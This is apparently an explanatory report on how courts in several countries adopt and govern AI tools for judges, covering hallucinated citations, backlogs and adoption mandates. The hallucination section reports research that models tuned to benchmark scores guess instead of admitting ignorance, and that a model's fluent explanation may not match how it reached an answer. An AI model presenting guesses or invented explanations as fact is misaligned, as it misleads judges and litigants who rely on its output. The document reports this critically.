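# AI tools for judges: introducing them in courts, assessing the risks and answering judges' objections

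## What AI tools do in courts and why courts want them

An AI tool for judges is software, based on machine learning or a statistical model, that helps a judge or court staff prepare, research, draft or decide a case. Some of these tools do clerical work, such as transcribing what a witness said. Others contribute more directly to the decision by proposing which law applies or drafting the ruling. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares the judiciaries of Brazil, China and the United States. It finds such tools in all three, with much more central direction in Brazil and China than in the United States, where courts mostly run local experiments. Isabela Ferrari is a federal judge in Brazil and sat on the working group for its rules on generative AI.

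### A case from filing to judgment

Take an imaginary dispute. A builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid bill, and the homeowner replies that the new roof leaks.

After the builder's lawyer files the claim online, court staff have to check that it is complete. India is testing a tool for this step, developed with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, that flags defects in petitions and extracts basic case data. Some 200 lawyers have access to the prototype, according to the Press Information Bureau's *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026), the government's account of its court computerisation project. The next step is to sort the claim. Software can compare it with the court's records and warn staff if the same dispute is already before another judge or the builder has sued too late. It can also suggest which procedure fits and group the claim with similar ones.

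The case then needs a hearing date. Judges in England and Wales plan to use a tool that identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings, according to the UK Government's June 2026 press release *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. The tool is for criminal trials, so it would not schedule a dispute about a roof. At the hearing, speech-to-text software can produce the transcript. India's Supreme Court publishes machine transcripts of argument in its constitutional cases, and Indian judges are trying out dictation and translation software for their orders. India has many languages, and by March 2025 its courts had used software to help translate more than 83,000 judgments into 18 of them.

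After the hearing, a tool can summarise the pleadings and build a chronology showing when the builder finished, when the homeowner first complained and when the builder sent the bill. According to Ferrari and colleagues, judges also use generative AI to look for inconsistencies in testimony and to prepare questions for expert witnesses. Search tools can suggest statutes and precedents, and India is piloting one called LegRAA. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, is more cautious about legal research. It lists summarising among the potentially useful tasks, provided that judges still read the underlying documents, but it advises against using AI for legal research that a judge cannot verify independently, and against using it for legal analysis. Its warnings mainly concern public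 chatbots, which may partly explain the difference.

The last stage is the judgment. A tool can polish what the judge has written, produce a complete first draft or recommend a result. The line between searching for similar cases and recommending a result is unclear. If a tool returns five disputes about leaking roofs, and in all five the judge cut the builder's bill by a third, the judge reading them now has a figure in mind. Ferrari and colleagues class the use of similar cases as models for a ruling as high-risk for roughly this reason, because it approaches the core of judging.

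### Risk scores and language models

Much of the sorting above relies on what Ferrari and colleagues call predictive AI, which finds patterns in past data and applies them to a new case. The best-known example in the courts is the risk score used in criminal cases, a statistical estimate, shown to a judge, of how likely a defendant is to miss court or offend again. Some American courts use a risk-scoring system called COMPAS.

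To build a risk-scoring tool, developers collect the records of past defendants, including facts such as age and earlier convictions, and note who went on to offend. A statistical procedure then finds the weights for those facts that best fit the known outcomes. The program applies the same weights to a new defendant to produce a score. In an invented example, if 300 of 1,000 past defendants with a given profile offended again, the next defendant with that profile gets a score of about 30 percent, even if he differs from them in ways the program doesn't take into account.

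A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that answers by predicting likely next words. It produces text, whereas a risk-scoring tool only calculates a number. Today, a language model would produce the summaries, chronologies and drafts in the builder's case.

The difference between risk scores and language models matters because they go wrong in different ways. A risk score's faults are statistical. It may run too high for one group of people, for example, which nobody can see from a single defendant's number. To find the fault, someone has to compare many scores with what the defendants later did. If the method is a trade secret, as critics have complained about COMPAS, the defendant also has little basis for challenging the score. A language model can make up a precedent, but anyone with a law library can check the citation. It may also answer the same question differently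 the next time, because it picks its words partly at random.

### How a language model invents a case

The model takes the user's question as text and uses patterns in its training text to compute a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. After "the defendant shall pay the claimant's", the word "costs" might get 80 percent and "losses" 5 percent (these figures are invented). The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is finished. It does not look the answer up at any point in this loop. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary therefore tells judges that a public chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words and "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

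A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Case citations invite the error. An American citation like "995 F.2d 348" gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page. The form never varies, so a model reproduces it perfectly. Which case begins on that page is an arbitrary fact, and no amount of skill with language will reveal it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give this very citation as an example: it appeared under the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, when the case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

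Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the point about arbitrary facts into mathematics. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. They first show that a model which cannot tell true statements from false ones will also produce false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, they then derive a lower limit:

error rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text − small corrections

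The share of facts that appear only once in the training text is a standard statistical proxy for the share that the text misses altogether. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The same problem seems to apply to court decisions, because lawyers cite a few landmark cases constantly and most others hardly ever. A model will therefore probably make the fewest errors on the cases a judge already knows.

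This limit applies to models that answer. A model could avoid the error by admitting ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models often don't because of how they are usually tested. Nine of the ten well-known tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model for high scores teach it to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost nine points, the same guess would lose eight points on average, while "I don't know" would still score zero.

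Hallucination also covers more than invented cases. Liu and colleagues, working from American court filings, distinguish five faults in a citation:

- The case does not exist.
- The name belongs to one case and the reference to another.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quoted words are not in the judgment.
- The case is real but does not support the point.

A clerk with a good database can catch the first two in a minute, but somebody has to read the case to catch the last. On this study's evidence, courts also can't just wait for better models. Across eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, the rate of false citations fell steeply and then rose again. The series stops at GPT-5.1, so it doesn't show how 2026 models would do.

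### What a legal database changes

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds passages relevant to the judge's question in a collection of statutes or judgments. The model receives the question and those passages, and writes its answer from them. It can then copy a citation from a real document, which the judge can open and check.

This makes the model much less likely to invent things, but it still composes the answer word by word, and the search can introduce other errors. The passages may be on the right topic without answering the question, or they may conflict. The model sometimes misses the decisive sentence in the middle of a long extract. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly, warns that a false statement from an early round can steer later searches towards results that support it.

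Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems of this kind on European data protection law and a national civil code. They found that 8 to 48 percent of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the legal text. Among the questions that legal experts wrote by hand, those containing a mistaken assumption caused particular trouble. This should interest judges, since one side's pleadings will often contain such an assumption.

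Access to a database also changes the kind of errors a tool makes. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), systems without a database made up entire citations, while systems with one tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete. In the builder's case, the tool might accurately quote a limitation period from a statute that parliament has since amended. Checking that the source exists would not catch this error. In this respect a better tool is harder for the judge to check, because the judge has to know or find out that the law has changed.

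### The pressure of the backlog

Courts put up with these risks largely because they have too many cases. The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). At the end of 2019 it had 38,341. In 2025 it received 120,693 cases and completed 114,490. The growth has slowed, and the Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026) reported a fall in the first quarter of 2026, the first since 2023. The association opposes the government's plan to restrict jury trial, so it has reason to stress the improvement. By the end of June, there were more open cases than in December 2025.

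India's law minister told the upper house of parliament in July 2026 that 56.4 million cases (5.64 crore) were pending across all courts, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). Nearly 50 million of them were in the district and subordinate courts, according to official figures in Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*. Brazil had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, and Ferrari and colleagues calculate that a Brazilian judge issues 8.6 final rulings per working day. A judge working at that rate has an obvious use for a tool that summarises a file or drafts a routine judgment.

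Whether a tool can shorten the queue depends on what causes it. In 2025, a quarter of Crown Court trials were "ineffective", meaning that they did not go ahead on the day and had to be rescheduled, up from 16 percent in 2019. A tool that picks out trial-ready cases is aimed at that problem, unlike one that produces transcripts faster. In India, the queue is partly due to a shortage of judges, which software cannot fix, though it may save sitting judges some hours. *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (Mohanty, 2026) quotes a retired High Court judge who calls the delays a failure of appointments.

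### Who runs the courts

A judge who wants to adopt or drop such a tool has to deal with several levels of authority, whose responsibilities vary by country. A justice ministry, which is part of the government, typically finances the courts and may pay for their technology, as in the British plans for AI legal assistants in the Crown Court. A court administration manages staff, buildings and computers. In England and Wales, for example, a clerk needs approval from a manager in the courts service to use an AI tool on an official laptop.

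Many countries also have a judicial council, which governs the judiciary and usually includes a large share of judges. Brazil's National Council of Justice sets national policy for the courts, monitors their performance and regulates their technology. It supervises every court except the Supreme Court. Each first-instance judge runs a unit that is both courtroom and office, and many have used that freedom to try out digital tools. India is building its oversight bodies within the courts. The Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* describes draft regulations of June 2026 that provide for a committee in each High Court and a Supreme Court body to approve tools for the whole country. The money, however, comes from a government project, which has set aside 53.57 crore rupees for AI, less than one percent of its budget.

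Arrangements like these affect two kinds of judicial independence. Institutional independence is the freedom of the courts as a body from control by government or parliament. India's law minister invoked it when he gave parliament the backlog figures and said that disposing of cases was exclusively a matter for the judiciary. Individual independence is the freedom of each judge to decide a case without pressure from anyone, including senior judges and court managers. It comes with personal responsibility, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary holds judges answerable for everything issued in their name, even if software helped write it.

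A court system can have one freedom without the other. If a council of judges orders every judge to consult its drafting tool, the government is not involved, but the judge in the builder's case may feel she has to explain why she departed from the draft. She can ignore an optional tool supplied by a ministry, but the ministry's contractor still chooses which judgments the search will find.

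## Who decides to introduce AI, and whether judges must use it

An adoption mandate is a law, order or target that requires courts to introduce an AI tool or judges to consult one. These obligations are separate. For example, a court may have to install a drafting tool that its judges don't have to use, and a judge may have to read a risk score from a tool that her court had no part in choosing. Programmes with similar descriptions can therefore leave judges with very different amounts of freedom.

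### From a duty to a ban

At the compulsory end, judges have a duty to consult the tool. Some American states, for example, have laws that require judges to consider a risk score in certain criminal cases, though they can still decide against it.

A target for courts, such as the one China's top court set in 2022, requires them to have a system running by a certain date. It affects individual judges less directly, mainly through whoever has to report that the court has met it.

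Courts can also supply a tool and let judges decide whether to use it, as New Jersey seems to have done. Its court administration built a tool on a commercial language model, inside the judiciary's own network, so that judges and staff can upload internal documents and ask questions about them. According to Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, the pilot began with 11 participants in early 2025, and the tool now has more than 2,000 users. The administrative director, Judge Michael Blee, recalls that most judges first reacted with fear.

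Judges in Spain may use only the AI systems that the justice authorities or the judicial council give them, with one exception. Delgado Martín (2026), a judge of Spain's National High Court, summarises the rules in *Resumen de la Instrucción 2/2026*. The council audits the systems that judges are given. Judges may use an outside tool only for study or preparation, such as summarising or translating, and only if all the material comes from sources open to the public and no court data goes into the tool. A judge who breaks these rules may face consequences under the law that governs the judiciary. A system may generate a draft judgment only when the judge wants it, and the judge must be able to change every part of the draft.

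New York State's courts took a similar approach in October 2025 with an interim policy that specifies which models judges and staff may use, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025). The rules cover every device the courts own and, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025), court work on any other device, so they still apply when a judge does court work on her own laptop.

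In 2025, California's Judicial Council directed the state's 58 trial courts to write policies on generative AI, but it did not require them to use AI tools. It offered the courts a model policy, which they did not have to adopt, according to California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025).

The most restrictive policy is a ban, which some American federal judges impose on their staff. A court can get much the same result by never approving any AI tools. The Circuit Court of Cook County, which includes Chicago, has not yet cleared its judges to use them. Judge Nichole Patton, who sits there, told Law360 that "we have no clue" whether her colleagues use them anyway.

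### China: the top court sets the dates

On 8 December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a nationwide judicial policy that remains in force. It gave courts until 2025 to develop a competent AI system that would support their work in every area. By 2030 they are to have better rules, and applications that cover the whole judicial process.

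How binding the opinion is depends partly on the translation. China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022) said that courts "are required" to develop the system. A week later, in the same newspaper, Cao's *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* (2022) said the system "is expected to be set up". The opinion is not legislation. For criminal cases, the overview of China by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government lists no dedicated AI law, only the court's guidance and the ordinary rules on procedure and data protection. Still, a lower court has good reason to treat an instruction from the highest court that sets a deadline as an order.

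On paper, China requires its courts to introduce AI but does not require individual judges to use it. The opinion lets users choose whether to take the software's help, and it leaves the decision in every case to the judge.

Chinese judges who are free to refuse AI will most likely still use it when they have to search for similar earlier rulings, as they must in certain kinds of case, such as those without a settled rule. Ferrari and colleagues describe the Same Type Case Reference system, in which software finds and analyses comparable cases and drafts judgments. The duty is only to search, so in principle a judge could use an ordinary database. But with a very large collection of judgments, the software is probably the only practical way to search thoroughly.

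Local courts run their own projects under the national policy. Ferrari and colleagues mention regional "robojudges", self-service mediation and prediction tools, as well as a national language model for the judiciary. Shenzhen's courts use a language model to help judges get through their cases, and they credit it with a large rise in output. The top court sets the direction and the date, and local courts work out much of the rest, which allows quick adoption. As a result, a judge's freedom in practice may depend more on her own court's managers than on the wording of the national policy.

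The leadership has continued to promote the programme. In April of the target year, 2025, Deng Xiuming, a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, told a meeting of foreign chief justices that courts across the country were using big data and AI to speed up the development of their work, according to China Daily's *Deng Xiuming addresses SCO chief justices meeting on AI application in judiciary* (2025). In March 2026 the emphasis was on limits. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports the view that judges must remain the gatekeepers of fairness because judging involves value judgments. In the same report, Li Bin, a partner at a Beijing law firm, warns against relying on AI summaries alone and asks for detailed guidelines, which suggests that the limits are still fairly general. Training has also lagged behind the deadlines, at least in criminal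 justice, where the Blavatnik School calls it neither mandatory nor systematic.

### England and Wales: the ministry pays and the judges approve

In England and Wales, the funding for AI in courts and the permission to use it come from different bodies. On 9 June 2026 David Lammy, the Lord Chancellor and minister responsible for the courts, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court at a technology conference. The Ministry of Justice plans to develop them with legal experts and AI companies to help with routine casework, including research and case analysis. The UK Government said the aim was to improve productivity and shorten waits for victims. It promised to trial the assistants in "highly controlled environments" first, and said they would have to meet the standard judges and lawyers require before a wider rollout was considered. A transcription tool for judges' case notes was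 already being tested in the immigration and asylum tribunals.

The ministry had previously accepted that it could not tell judges how to use such tools. In November 2025 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told Parliament that the judiciary is constitutionally independent and has its own policies on AI. In the same answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025), she said that judges, like the ministry's civil servants, have secure versions of Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant.

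The judges set out their own terms four months after the Crown Court announcement, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026. The statement describes their approach as "cautious but positive". It is mainly for the senior judges who deal with the ministry and the courts service over pilots, training and adoption. The guidance for individual judges, last updated in October 2025, still applies. The statement is therefore largely about the judiciary's institutional independence, and it tells senior judges what to insist on when offered a tool.

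Scottish Legal News' *England* summarises the terms. Judges may use only approved tools for judicial purposes, and an approved tool has to meet three technical conditions:

- UK data residency, meaning that case material stays on computers in the United Kingdom.
- Enterprise data protection, the stronger confidentiality terms that suppliers offer to organisations and usually not to users of a free chatbot.
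- No web access, so that the tool cannot search the internet.

Disabling web access closes one route by which confidential text could leave the court, and it keeps unreliable web pages out of the tool's answers. But the tool then can't look up current law unless the court connects it to a legal database. This restriction therefore suits a tool that summarises files better than one that does legal research.

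A steering group under the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, controls the introduction of AI tools. It examines the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection questions before any new product, or any new use of an existing product, can proceed. New uses matter because a supplier can add functions to software that judges already have. The group also provides a way to raise concerns.

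The judiciary has started with work it regards as lower-risk, piloting AI for summarising, transcription, redaction, chronologies, plain-language documents, document analysis and administrative tasks. It used the pilots to examine how accurate the output is and how much human checking each use needs. The amount of checking matters because a summary saves no time if checking it takes as long as reading the file.

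The statement also bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. A program that recommended a sentence would probably break this rule, while one that put letters in date order would not. Document analysis is harder to classify, because a tool that points out a contradiction between two witness statements comes close to assessing evidence, even if the judge decides what to make of it. The steering group will presumably have to settle such questions one by one.

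Neither the June plan nor the October statement, as summarised, requires any judge to use an AI tool. The judiciary can also refuse one. The steering group can reject a Crown Court assistant, but it can't make the ministry pay for something judges would find more useful. The ministry designed the assistants for "legal professionals and staff", a wider group than judges. The judges' rules don't apply to a prosecutor who prepares a case with an assistant, though the judge will have to deal with the result.

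### US federal courts: a policy in every district

The American federal courts have no equivalent of the Chinese opinion or the English steering group, but their central administrative body set up a task force in 2025. The task force sent interim guidance to all federal judges and staff on 31 July that year. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) describes the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI, recommends verifying everything the software produces, and encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which "locally approved" tools may be used.

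Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, as Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas explains in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). He has also complained that there are "basically 94 independent IT departments" and "no standards right now". "No standards" is a slight overstatement, given the interim guidance, but that guidance leaves the approval of tools to each district, so judges can't learn from it which tools are safe to use.

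Judges have partly filled the gap themselves. At the start of 2026, Rodriguez and two colleagues founded the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium, where judges train one another and ask questions without suppliers present. It had about 350 members by June. Rodriguez is also working on a tool for his own district that other federal courts could later adopt. In Florida, Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli told a conference in March that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Under the Spanish or English rules, he would first have had to check whether the tool was on the approved list.

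State courts have somewhat more central direction. On 24 November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee to study the risks of AI, recommend safeguards and training, and report to the court. Judge Patton of Cook County, who did not know which AI tools her colleagues were using, is a member.

### How many federal judges use AI

The most careful count comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey run from Northwestern University. Judge Rodriguez is a co-author, though only the Northwestern researchers saw the raw replies. The researchers listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, randomly selected 502 in proportion to the size of each group, and emailed them a short questionnaire in December 2025. Of these, 112 (22.3 percent) replied. Bankruptcy judges had the highest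 response rate, at about a third. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw any conclusion about appeals courts.

Just over 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though most of them used one infrequently. About 22 percent used one weekly or daily, 20 percent monthly and 20 percent rarely, while 38 percent never did. The most common tool was the AI built into Westlaw, a commercial legal database, which 38 percent had used, followed by ChatGPT at 29 percent.

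Judges mainly used these tools for legal research (30 percent) and for reviewing documents (15.5 percent). Of 110 judges, only two reported using AI to draft documents for filing in a case, such as orders and opinions. Five used it to inform decisions, and two ticked "make decisions", though the survey doesn't show what those two meant.

Between about half and 60 percent of respondents reported using AI, depending on the question. When the researchers asked about particular tasks, 51 percent of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the listed tools. The researchers suggest that these judges forgot or use the tools too rarely to count it. Some may also not think of a search function inside a familiar database as AI.

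Extending this to all federal judges is riskier. If the 112 were a random draw, sampling error would be about nine percentage points either way. But judges chose whether to reply. Those interested in AI may have been more likely to, or those with something to hide less likely. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply had ever used AI, the share of users in the sample would be 14 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the wide range is a reason not to write, as Law360 did, that "more than half the federal judges in the country" are experimenting with AI.

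The survey is more informative about who decides, because 108 judges were asked what they allow in their own chambers, the small office of law clerks and assistants who work for a single judge.

| Policy for staff in chambers | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |
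| Nobody works in chambers | 4.6% |

American practice therefore varies even within a district. Two judges in one courthouse may have opposite rules, and the label on a judge's policy doesn't fully describe what it allows. One judge who "permitted and encouraged" AI barred it from generating orders or opinions. Another, who "formally prohibited" it, let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. Those two chambers might work in almost the same way. A judge without an official policy wrote that anyone could use AI, or call their cousin, as long as the result was correct.

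Several comments came from judges who wanted an AI tool but had none. One wrote that the judiciary's approved AI tools were "basically nil" and reported using Westlaw's instead. Another wanted to use AI in a legal database but did not yet have permission. A third was waiting for a pilot elsewhere to finish. Most judges had no training either. About 46 percent said their court administration had offered none, and 16 percent did not know whether it had. Roughly three-quarters of those offered training had taken it. This suggests that few judges use AI regularly partly because they lack tools and training, and that regular use could rise quickly if the central administration bought a tool for everyone.

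### Mexico: permission first, rules later

According to *Los jueces y la IA*, an opinion column in Cuarto Poder, the full bench of Mexico's Supreme Court agreed on 4 September 2026 that the justices' offices could use AI. Unusually, it reportedly did so without first specifying a tool, a supplier or guidelines. If this is right, the decision allowed justices to use AI without requiring it, and gave those who wanted to use it no guidance on what to avoid.

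Judges had already used AI before they were given permission. In September 2025 one of the justices, Arístides Guerrero, consulted an AI tool during a session of the full court to explain a legal concept. Galindo (2026), in *Cuando la IA nos gane el juicio (II)*, describes the consultation as secret and adds that Guerrero later acknowledged using AI and said he would continue. In the same year a federal appeals panel used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to help calculate the amount of a financial guarantee. The case led to two published statements of principle, one of which requires transparency and human supervision, so federal judges had at least some guidance from case law before September 2026.

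Backlogs put considerable pressure on courts to introduce AI. Galindo reports that 210,459 files in the federal courts are running late, nearly 63 percent of the cases ready for a decision. Many of the 881 judges elected in 2025 also took over courts full of half-finished cases. The Cuarto Poder column argues that an official assistant for finding precedents and summarising files would help them catch up, but that courts first need rules on permitted and prohibited uses, secure servers and a requirement to note any use of AI in the file.

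Some rules have appeared since. In November the high court of the State of Mexico, the populous state around the capital, issued an agreement on AI. Gómez (2026), in *La respuesta de Tribunales al uso que dan los abogados*, responded by calling for compulsory workshops for court staff and lawyers. By 26 November El Financiero's *¿Puede la IA impartir justicia?* (2026) had discussed provisions under which judges and litigants both remain answerable for what they produce with AI. The lack of guidelines in September may therefore not reflect the situation at the end of the year.

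The same Supreme Court made its case-assignment software compulsory for all nine justices and published how it works, whereas it left the use of AI optional and at first released almost no information about it. The court began assigning cases by algorithm in October, according to Domínguez (2026), in *Corte moderniza distribución de expedientes para ministros con el algoritmo*. The program follows fixed rules, so it falls outside the definition of an AI tool used here. It normally distributes cases at random. If a justice's draft fails to win a majority, the program reassigns the case at random to one of the justices who voted against the draft, and it leaves out anyone legally barred from hearing the case.

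### Compulsion without an order

Judges can lose the choice of whether to use AI even if nobody orders them to use it, most directly through caseload targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge works 40 hours a week and spends four hours on each judgment, so she finishes ten. Her colleagues who use a drafting tool spend three hours and twenty minutes on each and finish twelve. If the court raises everyone's target to twelve, a judge who prefers to write her own judgments has to work 48 hours a week, even though the tool is still optional.

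For this to happen, somebody has to expect judges to use the time saved to decide more cases. Shenzhen's courts report that, with their language model, each judge decided on average 249 more cases in 2025 than in 2024. The figure doesn't prove that the courts raised their targets. But once a court publishes such a number, a judge who falls well short of it will probably have to explain why.

Making an AI tool the default puts less pressure on judges than requiring them to use it. Once judges have a secure assistant, as those in England and Wales do with Copilot, using it is easier than looking for another, which may well keep some of them away from public chatbots. The effect would be stronger if the software acted without a request. If an AI summary appears whenever a judge opens a file, she has read part of it before deciding whether she wanted it. Spain addresses this problem by allowing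 a system to generate a draft judgment only when the judge wants one, but the rule does not cover other kinds of output.

Staffing can have a similar effect over a longer period. A judge who doesn't want to use software to prepare chronologies and check citations can give that work to a law clerk. If the clerk leaves and the court doesn't hire another because the software can do the work, the next judge can still refuse the tool, but she will have to do the work herself. This argument is based on incentives, and the American survey doesn't test it. Judge Patton describes a related difficulty in Cook County, where litigants without lawyers now send in large amounts of material that seems to come from AI, and judges without clerks have to get through it. Galindo makes a similar point about Mexico, where nearly three-quarters of the law firms in one survey had adopted an AI tool. He believes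 that firms are bringing more claims as a result, while the courts issue no more judgments than before. Judges may therefore turn to AI because the litigants and lawyers who write to them already use it.

Judges also face professional pressure to learn about AI. Ethics authorities in Michigan and West Virginia have advised judges to keep up with new technology, and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told Law360 that refusing to learn about AI is "an absolute no-go". Judges can learn how a tool works without having to use it, and they need that knowledge even to refuse it sensibly. In a performance review, though, an expectation that judges understand AI could easily become an expectation that they use it.

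A court that allows only approved AI tools but has approved none has in effect banned AI, and some judges and staff will then use whatever tools they can find. The Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Provincia de Buenos Aires' *Res. 1719* (2026) starts from the premise that AI has already entered daily work "formally and informally". Where that has happened, the question of whether to introduce AI is partly out of date, but court leaders still have to decide which tools people use and whether anyone knows about it.

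### Questions that reveal a mandate

Since the formal wording settles so little, a judge who receives a plan for a new tool could put these questions to whoever is proposing it:

- **Does the obligation fall on the court or on the judge?** A target for courts may still leave each judge free, but somebody should confirm this in writing.
- **What happens to a judge who never opens the tool?** If the answer involves a conversation with a senior judge, the tool is less optional than it sounds.
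- **Does a judge have to give reasons for departing from the output?** A duty to explain disagreement makes agreement the easier course.
- **Does the output appear before the judge asks for it?** If so, she should be able to switch it off permanently and not only close it each time.
- **Do any targets, budgets or staffing plans assume that the tool saves time?** This is the question most likely to uncover a mandate that nobody has announced.
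- **Can the judge still do the task in another way?** She would need a clerk, an ordinary database or enough hours.
- **Who can see whether she used it?** Usage records help to find faults, but a manager can also use them to compare judges.
- **Who can withdraw the tool, and how quickly?** A judiciary that can approve a tool but can't stop it has given up a good part of its control.

For England and Wales, the October statement answers the question about approval fairly well. The question about budgets is more open, because the ministry has justified the Crown Court assistants by the time they are supposed to save. If it later plans sitting days or staff numbers around those savings, judges will be under pressure to use the assistants even though the steering group never required it. The question about budgets should be raised during the trials of the assistants, before anyone has budgeted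 for the savings.

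## Sorting court tasks by risk

A court that is allowed to introduce AI must still decide which tasks to give it. Some rules list permitted and forbidden tasks. Others give each tool a risk grade, which determines how closely the court must monitor it. Both approaches depend on how directly the output feeds into the judge's decision and how much harm a mistake could do. Mistakes usually do more harm when the output feeds directly into the decision, but there are exceptions. Scheduling doesn't involve the merits of a case, yet if software puts a bail application at the bottom of Friday's list, the applicant may spend the weekend in jail.

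### India's draft: permitted tasks and absolute bans

One of the most detailed lists is in the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft that the court's AI committee published on 3 June 2026. It would apply to every court and tribunal in the country. The court extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July in its *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026). The association of advocates-on-record, the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, urged caution, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

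The rules still appear to be a draft, which is how the Hindi news outlet Jagran described them on 24 November 2026. Even a final version would not take effect everywhere at once, because the chief justice of each High Court would choose the starting date for the courts below it.

The draft lists eleven permitted uses, including scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research, checking citations, summarising documents, anonymising judgments and running chatbots that explain procedure to litigants. Each use needs written approval from a national body at the Supreme Court or a committee of judges in the High Court, and an officer to supervise it. Some uses have extra conditions. For example, an officer must certify that a transcript is accurate, and a person must compare a translation with the original. Jagran reports that Kerala's High Court already requires its trial courts to record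 witness testimony with a tool called Adalat AI.

The draft sets no specific condition for summaries, but a general rule requires reasonable care to verify any AI output before using it. The officer responsible for the tool may skip this verification if she records her reasons in writing. The draft doesn't limit what counts as a reason, so a judge's heavy workload would presumably qualify.

The draft also bans nine uses, and no authority can relax the bans. The clearest ban stops courts from using AI to estimate whether a defendant will flee or offend again, whether he qualifies for bail, or whether a party or witness is credible. Another covers any prediction of how parties, witnesses or lawyers will behave. An Indian court could therefore almost certainly not use COMPAS, however accurate its risk scores were. Courts won't have to argue about how accurate a score must be, but they will never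 learn whether a good score would have kept fewer people in jail than judges do unaided.

An AI tool could still summarise a bail application or find precedents on bail. It could even advise on a sentence, as long as the judge evaluates the advice independently. Several other "absolute" bans are also more like conditions. For instance, courts may not train a system on personal data without approval, and no system may decide a case unless a human is involved.

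The ban on opaque systems is the hardest to apply. It covers any unexplainable tool that may materially affect a person's rights or liberty. The draft treats a tool as explainable if it can give an account of its reasoning that a layperson can understand. A language model can always produce a fluent account, but that account may not match how it reached the answer. Read literally, the definition would include a tool whose explanations are clear but wrong. If the committees required a true account of the calculation, probably no large language model would qualify as explainable.

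Drafting judgments is on neither list. The definition of a court process includes drafting, and one of the planned committees is to develop tools that "assist in adjudication", so the subject was not overlooked. A court would need specific approval for a drafting tool, and the authority would have to record its reasons for granting or refusing it. In practice, each High Court would decide on the most contested use of AI separately, request by request.

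Those decisions would start from a presumption in favour of AI. Under the draft, every court should actively look for tools that reduce delay or improve access to justice. An authority that refuses a tool must give written reasons and restrict it no further than its concern requires.

### Registers, audits and incident reports

Before approving a tool, the authority must receive an assessment of how it works, what data it was trained on, how it might fail where it will be used and how a person could get redress. The authority may also order a trial in an isolated environment, where no output can be used in a real decision. Making the trial optional seems a weakness for a tool that judges will use in contested cases, because the written assessment will rely heavily on what the supplier reports.

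Each court would keep an AI register listing its approved tools with their purposes, suppliers, conditions, assessments, audits and incidents. The purpose entry matters most for sorting tasks, because a court approves a tool for a stated purpose and any other use needs a new approval. If a judge starts asking a translation tool which side has the better case, anyone with access to the register can see that the court has not approved that use. Public access is subject to confidentiality and security, so a litigant might not be able to check.

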